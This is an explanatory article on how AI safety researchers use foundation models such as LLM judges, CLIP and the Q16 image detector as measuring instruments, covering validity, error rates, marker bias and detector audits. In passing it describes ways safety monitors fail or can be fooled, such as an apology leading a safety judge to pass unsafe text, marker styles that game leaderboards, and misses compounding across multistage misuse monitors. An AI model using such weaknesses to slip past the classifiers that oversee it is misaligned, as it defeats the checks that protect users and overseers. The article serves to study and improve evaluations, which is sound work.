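# Foundation-Model Behaviours as Measuring Instruments in AI Safety

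## What it means to measure with a model's untaught behaviour

AI safety researchers often use one machine-learning model to measure another. The measuring model is usually a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data and then adapted to many jobs. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Foundation models develop abilities that nobody set out to teach them, and researchers can use some of these abilities to measure other models.

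A safety team might send a chatbot 1,000 requests it should refuse, ask a second language model whether each answer is harmful, and report that 12% were, without anyone on the team reading the answers. The 12% is the rate at which the second model replied "yes". It may be close to the actual rate of harmful answers or far from it, and the team can't tell which from the figure alone.

Although this case is made up, the practice is common. OpenAI uses what it calls an autograder to score its models' refusals for a public safety hub, as eWeek reported, and most of the models scored near 0.99. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a test of political even-handedness that uses 1,350 pairs of opposed prompts, with another Claude model as the grader.

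Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. The instrument is the judge together with its prompt, its settings and the rule for reading its reply. Changing any of these creates a different instrument, even if the model's name stays the same.

### The measurement chain

All these instruments follow the same steps. The measuring model is given an item, such as a single chatbot answer, and a prompt elicits a response. A rule turns the response into a label such as "harmful", and somebody averages the labels to support a claim. With an image–text model, the item is a photograph, a red circle drawn on it elicits the response, and the rule is to pick the region whose marked image best matches a caption. With a network's activations (the vectors of numbers it computes internally), a small classifier called a probe elicits the response, and the rule is usually a threshold on the probe's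 score.

Every link, including the items, can change without producing an error message. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines the 160 "harmful" prompts behind a large published comparison of jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, the paper found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. A helpful answer to any of the other nine can still count as a successful attack, and the software runs without error.

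The elicitation is just as easy to disturb. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) introduces an open-source tool for stress-testing judges. It found that small formatting changes and paraphrasing can make them unreliable, and that no configuration was robust everywhere. A colleague who tidies the line breaks in a grading prompt may change the instrument, and so may a vendor who puts a new model behind an old name.

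The output rule, which determines how the code interprets the judge's reply, also affects the measurement. Suppose the code expects "yes" or "no" and the judge replies "partly" or stops halfway through a sentence. If the code defaults to "harmless", every malformed reply lowers the reported harm rate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this as part of a judge's reliability, and records whether each reply parsed and what the code did when it didn't.

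Two averages can share a name and still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one jailbreak had an attack success rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31 on the same model. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as having obtained a harmful answer. The lower-scoring jailbreak was judged on one output per request, while the higher-scoring one was judged on 392 and needed only one success. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

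People do catch such mistakes, but sometimes late. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. On 22 September, according to the card's change log, the company revised the model's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the original runs.

### Untaught, fine-tuned and specified behaviour

How much anyone can know about an instrument in advance depends on where its behaviour came from. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". For example, CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, attends to whatever someone circles in red, though nobody trained it to. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi reported this in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) and suspected that CLIP had learned it from circled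 images on the internet. They had no access to CLIP's full training data, so they searched a smaller public collection and found a few such images.

A prompted judge is a less pure case of untaught behaviour, because developers train language models to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. But nobody specified where a general-purpose model should draw the line between harmful and harmless when grading with a stranger's prompt. In that sense, the line is as untaught as the red circle.

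Because nobody designed an untaught behaviour, it has no documentation to check against. A thermometer comes with a stated range and error because the manufacturer designed it to those figures and tested it against them. An untaught behaviour has no intended range, promised error rate or list of inputs on which to expect failure. Nobody has promised to keep it when the model is retrained either, and a developer who doesn't know it existed can't mention its loss in the release notes. Users have to test how the behaviour performs, and their findings hold for the model and items they tried.

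Fine-tuning, or further training on examples chosen for one task, helps somewhat. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and Granite Guardian are fine-tuned models. Their developers typically work from a written taxonomy of categories such as violence, hate speech and weapons, so users can at least check the labels against it. But training only approximates the taxonomy. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which adding an apology to an unsafe text could make a safety judge pass it as harmless.

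A specified function differs from these because somebody wrote it down. ExploitBench is a cybersecurity test in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and deterministic programs check how far it got. Anyone with the code can read what counts as success. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results on ExploitBench and on ExploitGym, which combines a programmed check with a model's judgement. In ExploitGym, a secret string shows whether the model broke in, and a judge, which is the same model that is taking the test, then decides whether it used the intended flaw. Experts had audited some transcripts, so the judge's decisions could be compared with theirs. Many judges can't be validated this way because no such audits exist for them.

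### Where the labels go

Evaluation scores are the most visible use. In the same system card, Anthropic reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model with extra safeguards. The test covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, without a system prompt. The company calls its grading "deliberately conservative". Many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but contained procedural detail. A laxer rule would have given the same answers a higher score.

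Developers also use labels to filter content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in sensitive domains such as biology, and a slower reasoning model that then reviews it. For images and video, the reasoning model can block an unsafe output while the system is still generating it. Chehbouni and colleagues find that judges also label the preference data that developers use to train the next model.

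Monitoring works in a similar way. For cyber misuse, Anthropic runs a probe over all of Fable 5.1's traffic and passes flagged traffic to a trained language-model classifier. Errors compound across stages like these. If a probe catches 90% of harmful conversations and the classifier catches 90% of those that reach it, together they catch 81%. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) models this compounding for multi-stage automated evaluations.

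The least visible use is in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers have a language model read the passages that most strongly activate an internal feature and propose a name for the feature, such as "legal language" or "deception". Later work may then rely on that name.

### Evidence and ground truth

In any of these places, a team can use a label as evidence or as ground truth. A team that uses it as evidence treats it as one fallible observation. The team has some idea how often the judge errs, allows for that, and would change its mind if a careful reader disagreed. When the label is ground truth, the team takes it as correct and scores something else against it, so it can't detect the judge's errors because it has nothing to check the label against.

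Anthropic needed to know how often Fable 5.1's safeguards block legitimate defensive security work. It sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, used a language-model grader to decide which sessions were purely defensive, and measured how many of those the safeguards blocked. This test treats the grader's labels as ground truth. If the grader mistakes an attacker's session for a defender's and the safeguards rightly block it, the test records a false alarm. Such grading errors may be rare, but the block rate doesn't measure how often they occur.

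Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion, *s*, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a stated policy, from the judge, *J*. Experiments produce *J*, but people want conclusions about *s*. The gap matters more once developers optimise against the score. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), describes benchmark scores, reward signals and safety metrics as proxies that can improve while the property behind them stays uncertain.

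Human labels are the usual candidate for ground truth, but they have faults too. Chehbouni and colleagues point to decades of human evaluation with vague instructions and shifting definitions.

### Construct, reliability and validity

An instrument's construct is the property it is supposed to measure. In the opening case, the construct is harmfulness. Harmfulness can't be counted directly, as words can, so the team first has to define it and decide, for example, whether a reply about injecting drugs more safely is harmful. Safety evaluations usually use only a single label, safe or unsafe, but *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) splits that label into six criteria.

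Reliability is the extent to which an instrument gives the same result when a measurement is repeated. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of human–AI systems, covers stability over time, agreement between different versions of a test, and whether a test's components measure the same concept. Unreliability shows up as random error, which shrinks when averaged over many items.

Validity is how far a result reflects the construct and not something else. Failures of validity are systematic errors, so adding more items doesn't fix them. A biased judge run over a million answers gives a very precise but wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining unsafe output as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply that rule with perfect reliability, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

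*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) draws on the psychologist Samuel Messick to name two ways validity can fail. An instrument may leave out part of the construct, as a judge would if it caught violent instructions but missed fraud. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, such as the length of the answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with edited texts. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the construct and change it when a minimal edit does. Judges that scored 0.945 for steadiness scored only 0.319 for responsiveness.

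Validity also depends on how the scores are used. A judge that ranks two chatbots correctly may still be a poor basis for blocking individual messages. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting judges, observes that work on judges has often treated validity as a property of the judge itself.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the safety team now has people read 100 of the answers and treats their labels as ground truth.

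| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| People: harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge flags, 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless answers that it passes, 86 out of 90, or about 96%. The judge reports 12% harmful where the people found 10%, which looks like a small error, but a third of its flags are wrong and it misses a fifth of the harm. Overall accuracy is 94%. That sounds good until one notices that a program printing "harmless" every time would score 90%. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, gives that program 0 and the judge about 0.76. (It has nothing to do with the *J* that stands for a judge.)

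The reported rate follows from these quantities. If α is the true share of harmful answers, then on average

reported rate = sensitivity × α + (1 − specificity) × (1 − α)

With α at 10%, the formula gives 8% from real harm plus 4% from false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues use it to show how a judge's errors can create a false difference between two systems. In their example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first system, compared with a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the second.

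Distribution shift is a difference between the items someone validated an instrument on and the items they use it on. In the mildest form, only the frequency of harm changes. If the team uses its judge on ordinary traffic where 1% of answers are harmful, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the judge will flag about 52 of every 1,000 answers. Of those, 44 will be false alarms, and the reported rate will be about five times the true one. Usually the new items also differ in style, language or length, which changes sensitivity and specificity too, and the old table doesn't show by how much.

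### Two meanings of calibration

Some judges and most probes output a probability instead of a yes or no. In machine learning, such an instrument is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it scores as 70% likely to be harmful are harmful. A calibrated instrument may still be unable to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. If 10 of 100 answers are harmful, a judge that gives every answer a 10% chance of being harmful is perfectly calibrated on that set.

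To people who work with scales and thermometers, calibration instead means comparing an instrument's readings with known values and correcting the readings accordingly. The 100 answers can serve as a calibration set, meaning items that both people and the instrument have labelled. Once the team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can run the formula backwards to correct the reported 12% to 10%. A judge that outputs only "yes" or "no" can be calibrated in this sense, even though it gives no probabilities to check.

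## Marked images and image–text similarity scores

CLIP, the image–text model from the red-circle example, outputs a similarity score rather than a yes-or-no answer or a probability. The user has to decide what to compare that score with, and many of the problems with instruments built on CLIP start with that decision.

CLIP is a pair of neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on about 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, so that a picture's vector would lie closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. If u is the vector for image i and v is the vector for text t, the score is their cosine similarity:

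s(i, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A higher score means the two vectors point in more similar directions. To sort photographs of animals, a program scores each photograph against "an image of a dog", "an image of a cat" and so on, and picks the text with the highest score. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because a score of 0.25 might be the best match in one set of texts and the worst in another.

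### Finding things with a red circle

A single score for a whole photograph doesn't show where the described object is. The usual fix was to crop the picture and score each piece, but a crop of a single dog is hard to match to "fourth dog from the right" because the other dogs are gone. Shtedritski and colleagues kept the photograph whole and drew on it. An object detector first proposes boxes around objects in the picture. The program then makes one copy of the photograph per box, draws a red circle where the box is, and uses CLIP to score each copy against the description. After one correction, the copy with the highest score gives the location.

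The correction deals with regions that score high whatever the description is. Faces are the paper's example. Let s(a, q) be the score of the copy circled at place a against description q, and let Q be the set of all the descriptions in use. The program picks the place a with the highest value of

s(a, q) − (1/|Q|) × Σ s(a, q′), summed over every description q′ in Q

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the description is "the red umbrella". The copy with a circled face scores 0.27 and the copy with the circled umbrella scores 0.26, so the face ranks first on raw scores. But the face averages 0.25 over all descriptions and the umbrella only 0.20. Subtracting these averages leaves 0.02 for the face and 0.06 for the umbrella, so the program picks the umbrella. Q is therefore part of the instrument, since changing the other descriptions in it can change the answer for the same photograph and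 description.

The red circle worked better than cropping in a test that asked CLIP to match the names of a bird's body parts to places in a photograph. The circle got 58.2% right and cropping got 25.5%, both with a step that matches names and places one to one. Guessing gets 8.2%. On RefCOCO, a standard set of photographs with descriptions, the circle was better than an older method at finding people but worse at finding other objects, a difference that an average over both would hide. The circle found the right object 58.6% of the time when the object was a person and 39.9% when it was anything else. The older method, which scored crops and then applied hand-written rules for relations such as "left of", got 46.1% and 47.1%.

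### Why a circle, and why red

Shtedritski and colleagues also tried other markers on the birds. Averaged over colours and sizes, accuracy on the body parts was 33.5% with circles, 28.3% with arrows, 24.1% with squares and 21.5% with crosses. Among circles, red averaged 36.4%, followed by green at 34.3%, and yellow was lowest at 32.4%. Accuracy with red circles varied by about five points either way depending on their size, which is more than the gap between red and yellow, so the evidence for using red is weaker than the evidence for using circles.

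Elsewhere, the paper uses the best single version, a red circle that scored 46.5% without the one-to-one matching step. The method uses no labelled examples for training, but the circle was chosen using labelled images of birds, so it may not be the best marker for other kinds of pictures.

The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned about circles from the internet. To check whether it could have, they trained a small classifier to recognise images with markings and ran it over 6 million images from a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. They looked through the 10,000 highest-scoring images by hand and found 70 with annotations drawn on them, or about 0.001% of the 6 million. This is a lower bound, since the classifier may have missed some, and the 70 include markings of any kind. The classifier used CLIP's own image encoders, so it was probably best at finding the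 kinds of marking that CLIP already picks up. The search shows that such images exist and are rare, but testing whether they caused the behaviour would require training a model without them.

The behaviour depends heavily on the model and its training data, as one would expect if it comes from rare examples. The table gives the share of bird parts that each model matched correctly using the same method. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP, and names like ViT-L/14 describe the architecture of the image encoder.

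| Model | Training pairs | Encoder size (parameters) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 87 million | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 304 million | 47.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, larger input images | 400 million | 304 million | 58.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 304 million | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 632 million | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 2 billion | 1.84 billion | 50.4% |

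Accuracy on this task triples from the smallest CLIP model to the best one, while accuracy on ImageNet, the usual test of image classification, improves by only about 20%. Comparing the models on ImageNet would therefore give little indication that one of them barely responds to circles.

A larger training dataset does not guarantee a better score. CLIP's ViT-L/14 got 47.9%, while OpenCLIP's got only 33.9%, despite having the same architecture and five times as many training pairs. Even an OpenCLIP encoder twice the size did worse than the original. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that the makers of the larger dataset filtered for attractive pictures, which would have removed many screenshots and photographs with scribbles on them. Their guess is plausible. A team that replaced CLIP's ViT-L/14 with OpenCLIP's would have a weaker instrument, and the team couldn't tell this from the model's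 name.

### The marker changes what it marks

A circle drawn on an image is supposed to mark something without changing how the model classifies it. Shtedritski and colleagues tested this with 1,000 computer-generated faces. CLIP had to assign each face to a positive category such as "honest man", a neutral one such as "woman", or a criminal one such as "thief" or "suspicious person". Because the faces don't depict real people, every criminal label was an error. The largest CLIP model put 63.9% of the faces in the criminal category without a circle and 80.9% with a red circle.

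The same thing happened with 1,352 pictures of real people cropped from ordinary photographs. The criminal share rose from 29.8% to 47.9%, and the positive share fell from 22.7% to 1.6%. The likely reason is that news sites and police circle suspects and missing people, though the researchers say they can't be certain.

The effect varied between models, so a user could not correct for it by subtracting the same "red-circle bias" from each one. For RN50x16, a CLIP model with an older type of image encoder, the circle lowered the share of generated faces classified as criminal from 52.9% to 47.7%, but slightly raised the share for real people, from 43.0% to 46.9%. For the other four models, it raised the share on both sets by between 10 and 32 points. For their RefCOCO results, the researchers combined RN50x16 with the model that reached 80.9%.

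The circle's effect on the scores matters more in some comparisons than in others. When the program looks for an object, every copy of the photograph has a circle, so a shift that affects all the copies equally cancels out. But the shift biases the result when someone compares circled people with uncircled people or takes a circled person's label at face value. Subtracting the average over descriptions won't remove this bias, because the circle raises the scores of some descriptions ("criminal") and lowers those of others ("honest man").

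*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) measures an effect of this kind in newer vision-language models, which take pictures as input and answer in words. The model sees each short text once in black lettering and once in colour, and each time labels it positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The bias of a colour is the average score in that colour minus the average in black. The same design would work for any marker. A researcher would show the model the items with and without the marker, ask a question whose answer should not depend on it, and check whether the answers change.

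### When the marker belongs to the test

In the red-circle work, researchers use CLIP and the circle together as an instrument to measure the photograph. In visually prompted benchmarks, such as the well-known BLINK, they instead measure a vision-language model, and the marker is part of the test question. A question might show a photograph with points A and B marked and ask which is closer to the camera.

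Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested how much the marker's appearance matters. They gave nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, the same questions with 16 alternative marker styles. The default was a small red circle with its label above, and the alternatives changed the colour, shape, size or label. The two tasks were judging depth and finding the matching point in a second photograph.

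Accuracy on the same questions changed by up to 21% depending on the marker style. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on depth when the markers were red and lost to it when they were blue. The marker's size and label generally mattered more than its colour or shape. No style was best for every model, so any marker a benchmark designer chooses will favour some models over others.

Feng and colleagues also show how someone could use this to game a leaderboard. On BLINK's depth task, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, ranks fourth with the default marker. With square markers it drops to eighth, and with a larger label it rises to third, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/85, so one question is worth about 1.2 points. InternVL3-8B got 11 fewer questions right when it fell to eighth, but only one more right when it rose to third, while Gemini 2.5 Pro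 got one fewer.

On a small test, a one-question change could easily be due to chance. When the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from their larger pool, the rankings changed from set to set even though the marker stayed the same. They therefore used a paired bootstrap to separate the effect of the marker from chance variation in which questions were drawn.

The program draws N questions at random from a test of N questions, putting each one back before the next draw, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then computes the difference in the model's accuracy on these questions between the default marker and an alternative marker, and repeats the process many times. If the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero, changing the marker has an effect that the choice of questions doesn't explain.

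Testing both marker colours on the same questions makes the comparison much more precise, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both accuracies and so has little effect on the difference. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right with red markers and 77% with blue ones. If each figure came from a separate set of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the three-point gap would be about 3.6 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If both figures came from the same 1,000 questions, and the model got 60 right only with red and 30 right only with blue, the margin would be about 1.9 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap.

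Every model had a significant difference for at least one marker style, but this alone is weak evidence. With 16 comparisons per model at the 95% level, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result more than half the time if the comparisons were independent. The size of the differences is more convincing than the number that were significant.

The paper also reports a ratio, R, which is the variance of the paired difference, averaged over the marker styles, divided by the variance of the accuracy with the default marker. The researchers interpret a value of 1 or more as a sign that changing the marker disturbs accuracy at least as much as drawing a new set of questions. R is easy to misread because the variance of the paired difference depends mostly on how many answers switch between right and wrong, in either direction. If a marker corrects 100 of a model's answers and makes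 another 100 wrong, R is high but accuracy is unchanged.

Some of the disturbance comes from changes that people can barely see. JPEG compression discards fine detail to make image files smaller, and the loss is mostly invisible at the quality settings the researchers tried. These settings still reordered the models on BLINK's depth task. On MME, a more conventional benchmark that leans on general knowledge, only one pair of models swapped places. The difference makes sense if judging depth at a marked point depends more on fine detail than recognising a landmark does. A careful comparison therefore has to report the compression setting, which few people would think to record. Feng and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers average results over several marker styles and publish clean images with the marker coordinates, so that others can redraw the markers.

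### Newer models

Tests from 2026 suggest that a marker's colour matters less on average than it did, at least for the models tested. *ActionLens* (2026), a benchmark about who is doing what in a video, includes 2,000 questions about a person in a coloured box. It replaced the red boxes with blue ones and changed nothing else. Gemma-4-E4B scored 2.1 points higher with red, with an interval from 0.3 to 4.0. For Qwen3.5-27B, InternVL3.5-8B and VideoLLaMA3-7B, the interval for the difference included zero.

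Changing the colour of the box changed many of the models' answers about the same person, even when the average score stayed the same. InternVL3.5-8B scored 58.65% with both colours, but across the four models, the predictions with red and blue boxes agreed on only 77.5% to 92.3% of the questions. This hardly matters for a leaderboard, because the changes cancel, but it matters a great deal to anyone who acts on individual answers.

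Marks can also help, but not always. *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks* (2026) uses small vision-language models as graders. Drawing boxes on the images raised average accuracy from 0.728 to 0.840 when the models answered without reasoning step by step, and halved the number of tokens they used. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) added visual cues to spatial puzzles for 12 open models. Colour raised average accuracy on all five tasks where the researchers added it. Coordinate axes lowered average accuracy on 10 of 11 tasks, though on some of them by less than the margin of error.

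### Similarity scores as detectors of unsafe images

CLIP can also serve as a safety filter by scoring a picture against an idea such as "something bad". *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced the best-known example, Q16, which was built to help people document large image collections. The name comes from a standard questionnaire for datasets, whose sixteenth question asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or otherwise cause anxiety.

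The simplest version would compare each picture with two sentences, such as "This image is about something positive" and "This image is about something negative". Schramowski and colleagues tried this and found that it was poor at catching the bad images. They then dropped the sentences and learned the two text vectors directly:

1. They took a set of pictures that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Pictures with an average rating below 2.5 counted as inappropriate (962 of them), and pictures above 3.5 counted as acceptable (712).
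2. They left CLIP itself unchanged and adjusted only the two vectors, until the similarity scores sorted the rated pictures as well as possible.
3. To classify a new picture, Q16 computes its CLIP vector and the cosine similarity with each of the two learned vectors. The closer one gives the label.

Q16 agreed with the human ratings on 96.30% of the pictures held out from training, and training on just 60 pictures was enough to pass 90%. But the test was easier than one on the whole collection would have been, because it left out the 1,267 of 2,941 pictures (43%) with middling ratings, which people found hard to place. The figure shows that Q16 is very good at telling the clearly bad from the clearly good, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the pictures in between. It was also obtained with a CLIP model called ViT-B/16. A footnote explains that the released code uses a larger CLIP model by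 default, so people who download Q16 and quote 96.30% may be quoting the accuracy of a different instrument.

When Schramowski and colleagues ran Q16 on ImageNet, it flagged 40,501 of about 1.33 million pictures. The largest groups were gas masks (797), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), and it also flagged 554 ticks and 397 spiders. It found swastikas, scenes of torture and misogynistic pictures that an earlier survey by hand had missed. A picture of a spider may well cause anxiety, so these flags are defensible as answers to the sixteenth question, but less so as a count of unsafe images. The researchers meant Q16 as a first pass for a human reviewer, so they set it to flag generously and advised against deleting pictures based on its flags alone.

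The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator, uses the same scores differently. According to *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the checker stores the CLIP vectors of a fixed list of sexually explicit concepts. After the generator makes a picture, the checker computes the picture's vector and its cosine similarity with each stored vector. If any similarity exceeds a threshold, the user gets a black image.

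Q16 only requires a bad picture to lie closer to one vector than to the other, but the checker's threshold requires a given score to mean the same thing for every picture. The faces in the red-circle work show that some pictures score high with almost any text. The checker is also thinly documented. Qiu and colleagues count 17 concepts, while another paper, discussed below, reports 20.

### Scoring the removal of concepts

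Many researchers working on concept erasure, which aims to stop image generators from producing unsafe content, now use Q16 to count the unsafe pictures that remain, a use its makers didn't plan. In *Concept Corrector*, Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025) use it to measure how well they removed "shock" from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and report that the share of flagged pictures fell from 95.0% to 37.0%. They chose the test prompts whose pictures got the highest detector scores, which favours prompts whose pictures Q16 overrates. Some of the 95.0% may therefore be false alarms, and any edit that changed the pictures would remove some of those.

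The same paper uses CLIP to decide whether a picture still looks like a Van Gogh and to check that edited generators still follow their prompts. A blind spot in CLIP could therefore affect how the paper measures both sides of the trade-off between removing a concept and keeping everything else.

Recent papers still use Q16. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses both Q16 and NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts. In *OPSD-Erase*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use NudeNet for sexual content alone and Q16 for a broader mix of hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal content. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, their method reduces the share of flagged images from 35.6% to 4.0%.

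Results from Zheng and colleagues show why the flagged share isn't enough on its own. On Z-Image, a newer generator, a rival method reduced the share to 1.3%, compared with 4.1% for theirs. But with the rival method, the score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, fell from 61.21 to 14.48. A generator that can no longer draw most things will also produce few violent images, and the share flagged by Q16 doesn't distinguish this from a real safety improvement. The researchers don't count this result as a success, and they report prompt-following scores alongside the safety scores.

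### How often the detectors are wrong

The main audit of these detectors is by Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*. They collected about 10,000 pictures, some from the web and some AI-generated, and labelled each one safe or unsafe by hand in 11 categories. They report F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of flags that are right, and the share of unsafe pictures that the detector catches. It runs from 0 to 1. Q16's results vary a lot by category, and also by where the pictures came from:

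| Category | Q16 on web images (F1) | Q16 on AI-generated images (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Deception | 0.762 | 0.384 |
| Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Self-harm | 0.421 | 0.521 |
| Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |

In this audit, the Stable Diffusion checker does worse on AI-generated pictures, falling from 0.833 to 0.727 on sexual content, but whether Q16 does worse depends on the category. The common summary that detectors get worse on AI-generated pictures therefore does not always hold. Q16 is strongest on shocking images, which Concept Corrector uses it for. It is weak on hateful images, and OPSD-Erase uses it to score the removal of these, among other things.

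Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful pictures from both sources combined and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.53. GPT-4V, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%, for a J of about 0.43. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures.

Qu and colleagues found that misclassified AI-generated pictures often had an artistic style or a layout of several small pictures in a grid. Using altered versions of known unsafe pictures, they confirmed that detectors trained only on real photographs, including Q16, do worse as either feature gets stronger. This is a validity problem for concept erasure, because an edit that makes a generator's output more painterly could lower the share of pictures flagged even if their content stays the same.

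Papers also disagree about whether Q16 covers sexual content. Qu and colleagues conclude from its documentation and training data that it doesn't, and they leave that category blank. Schramowski and colleagues found general nudity among the ImageNet pictures it flagged. It probably catches some sexual content, but nobody in these papers has measured how much. OPSD-Erase reports a fall from 54.5% to 0.5% for the sexual prompts in its broader test, which it describes as scored with Q16. The separate NudeNet results support this finding, so the method very likely works, but the 0.5% depends on using Q16 for a category that Qu and colleagues, its main auditors, chose not to test.

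The three people who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So some of Q16's "errors" are probably pictures on which reasonable people differ.

Two later comparisons used only generated pictures. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three experts label about 8,000 of them. Plain CLIP, which picked the closest of four descriptions, caught 48% of the pictures showing horror. Its accuracy was 74.6%, but a program that never flagged horror would have scored about 71%. A model that answers the question "Does this figure show...?" with yes or no caught 95% of the horror pictures. The reported figures imply a J of about 0.34 for CLIP and 0.82 for the question-answering model, and the researchers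 chose the question-answering model for their benchmark.

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also compared detectors with human labels before choosing one. On 400 generated images, the Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the labels 59.0% of the time, a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion 73.5%, and the Moderation API, a commercial-style moderation service, 89.2%. The checker may have scored low partly because it looks only for explicit content, while the labels were "safe" or "unsafe". In both papers, a few hundred to a few thousand human labels were enough to rule out a detector that other researchers were still using.

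Authors can't skip that step by correcting their results with the error rates from UnsafeBench. In OPSD-Erase, Q16 flagged 4.7% of the edited generator's pictures for hate prompts. But if Q16 wrongly flags 16.6% of safe pictures, it would flag 16.6% even for a generator that never made a hateful picture. With these numbers, the formula from the previous section gives an impossible true rate of about −23%. The error rates don't carry over because Qu and colleagues found their pictures by searching for unsafe keywords, so even their safe pictures tended to resemble unsafe ones. An edited generator mostly produces bland pictures, on which Q16 must raise far fewer false alarms. The share of hateful pictures Q16 misses in that generator's output is also unknown, and measuring it would take human labels on that output.

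## Language models as judges of harmful output

A language model that grades text for harm is more flexible than an image detector such as Q16, because users can write their own definition of harm into the prompt.

### One judgement, step by step

The judge's prompt is a template into which a program inserts the user's request and the answer under test. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) includes one used with Selene Mini, a small general-purpose judge model. It instructs the judge to rely only on the rubric and to reply in a fixed format, with some reasoning followed by "Yes" or "No". The rubric comes last. The judge must decide whether the response is harmful, and "Yes" requires "clear, unambiguous harmful content", such as violence, hate speech or illegal activity. This wording decides some cases in advance, because an answer that hints at half of a dangerous method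 may be harmful without being unambiguously so.

The judge then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When the verdict is due, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The user can simply take the token that the model produces, or can read the two relevant probabilities and compute

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.30, the score is 0.60. The score contains information that the verdict alone does not, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both give a verdict of "Yes".

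Next, a parser, usually a few lines of code, searches the reply for the verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that compare two answers on several criteria, and its code records "no preference" when it can't find a verdict. Unscorable judgements were most common on the safety criterion, largely because GPT-3.5-Turbo often failed to respond. A judge with safety training may refuse to grade harmful text. To avoid this, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used an "uncensored" version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the judge.

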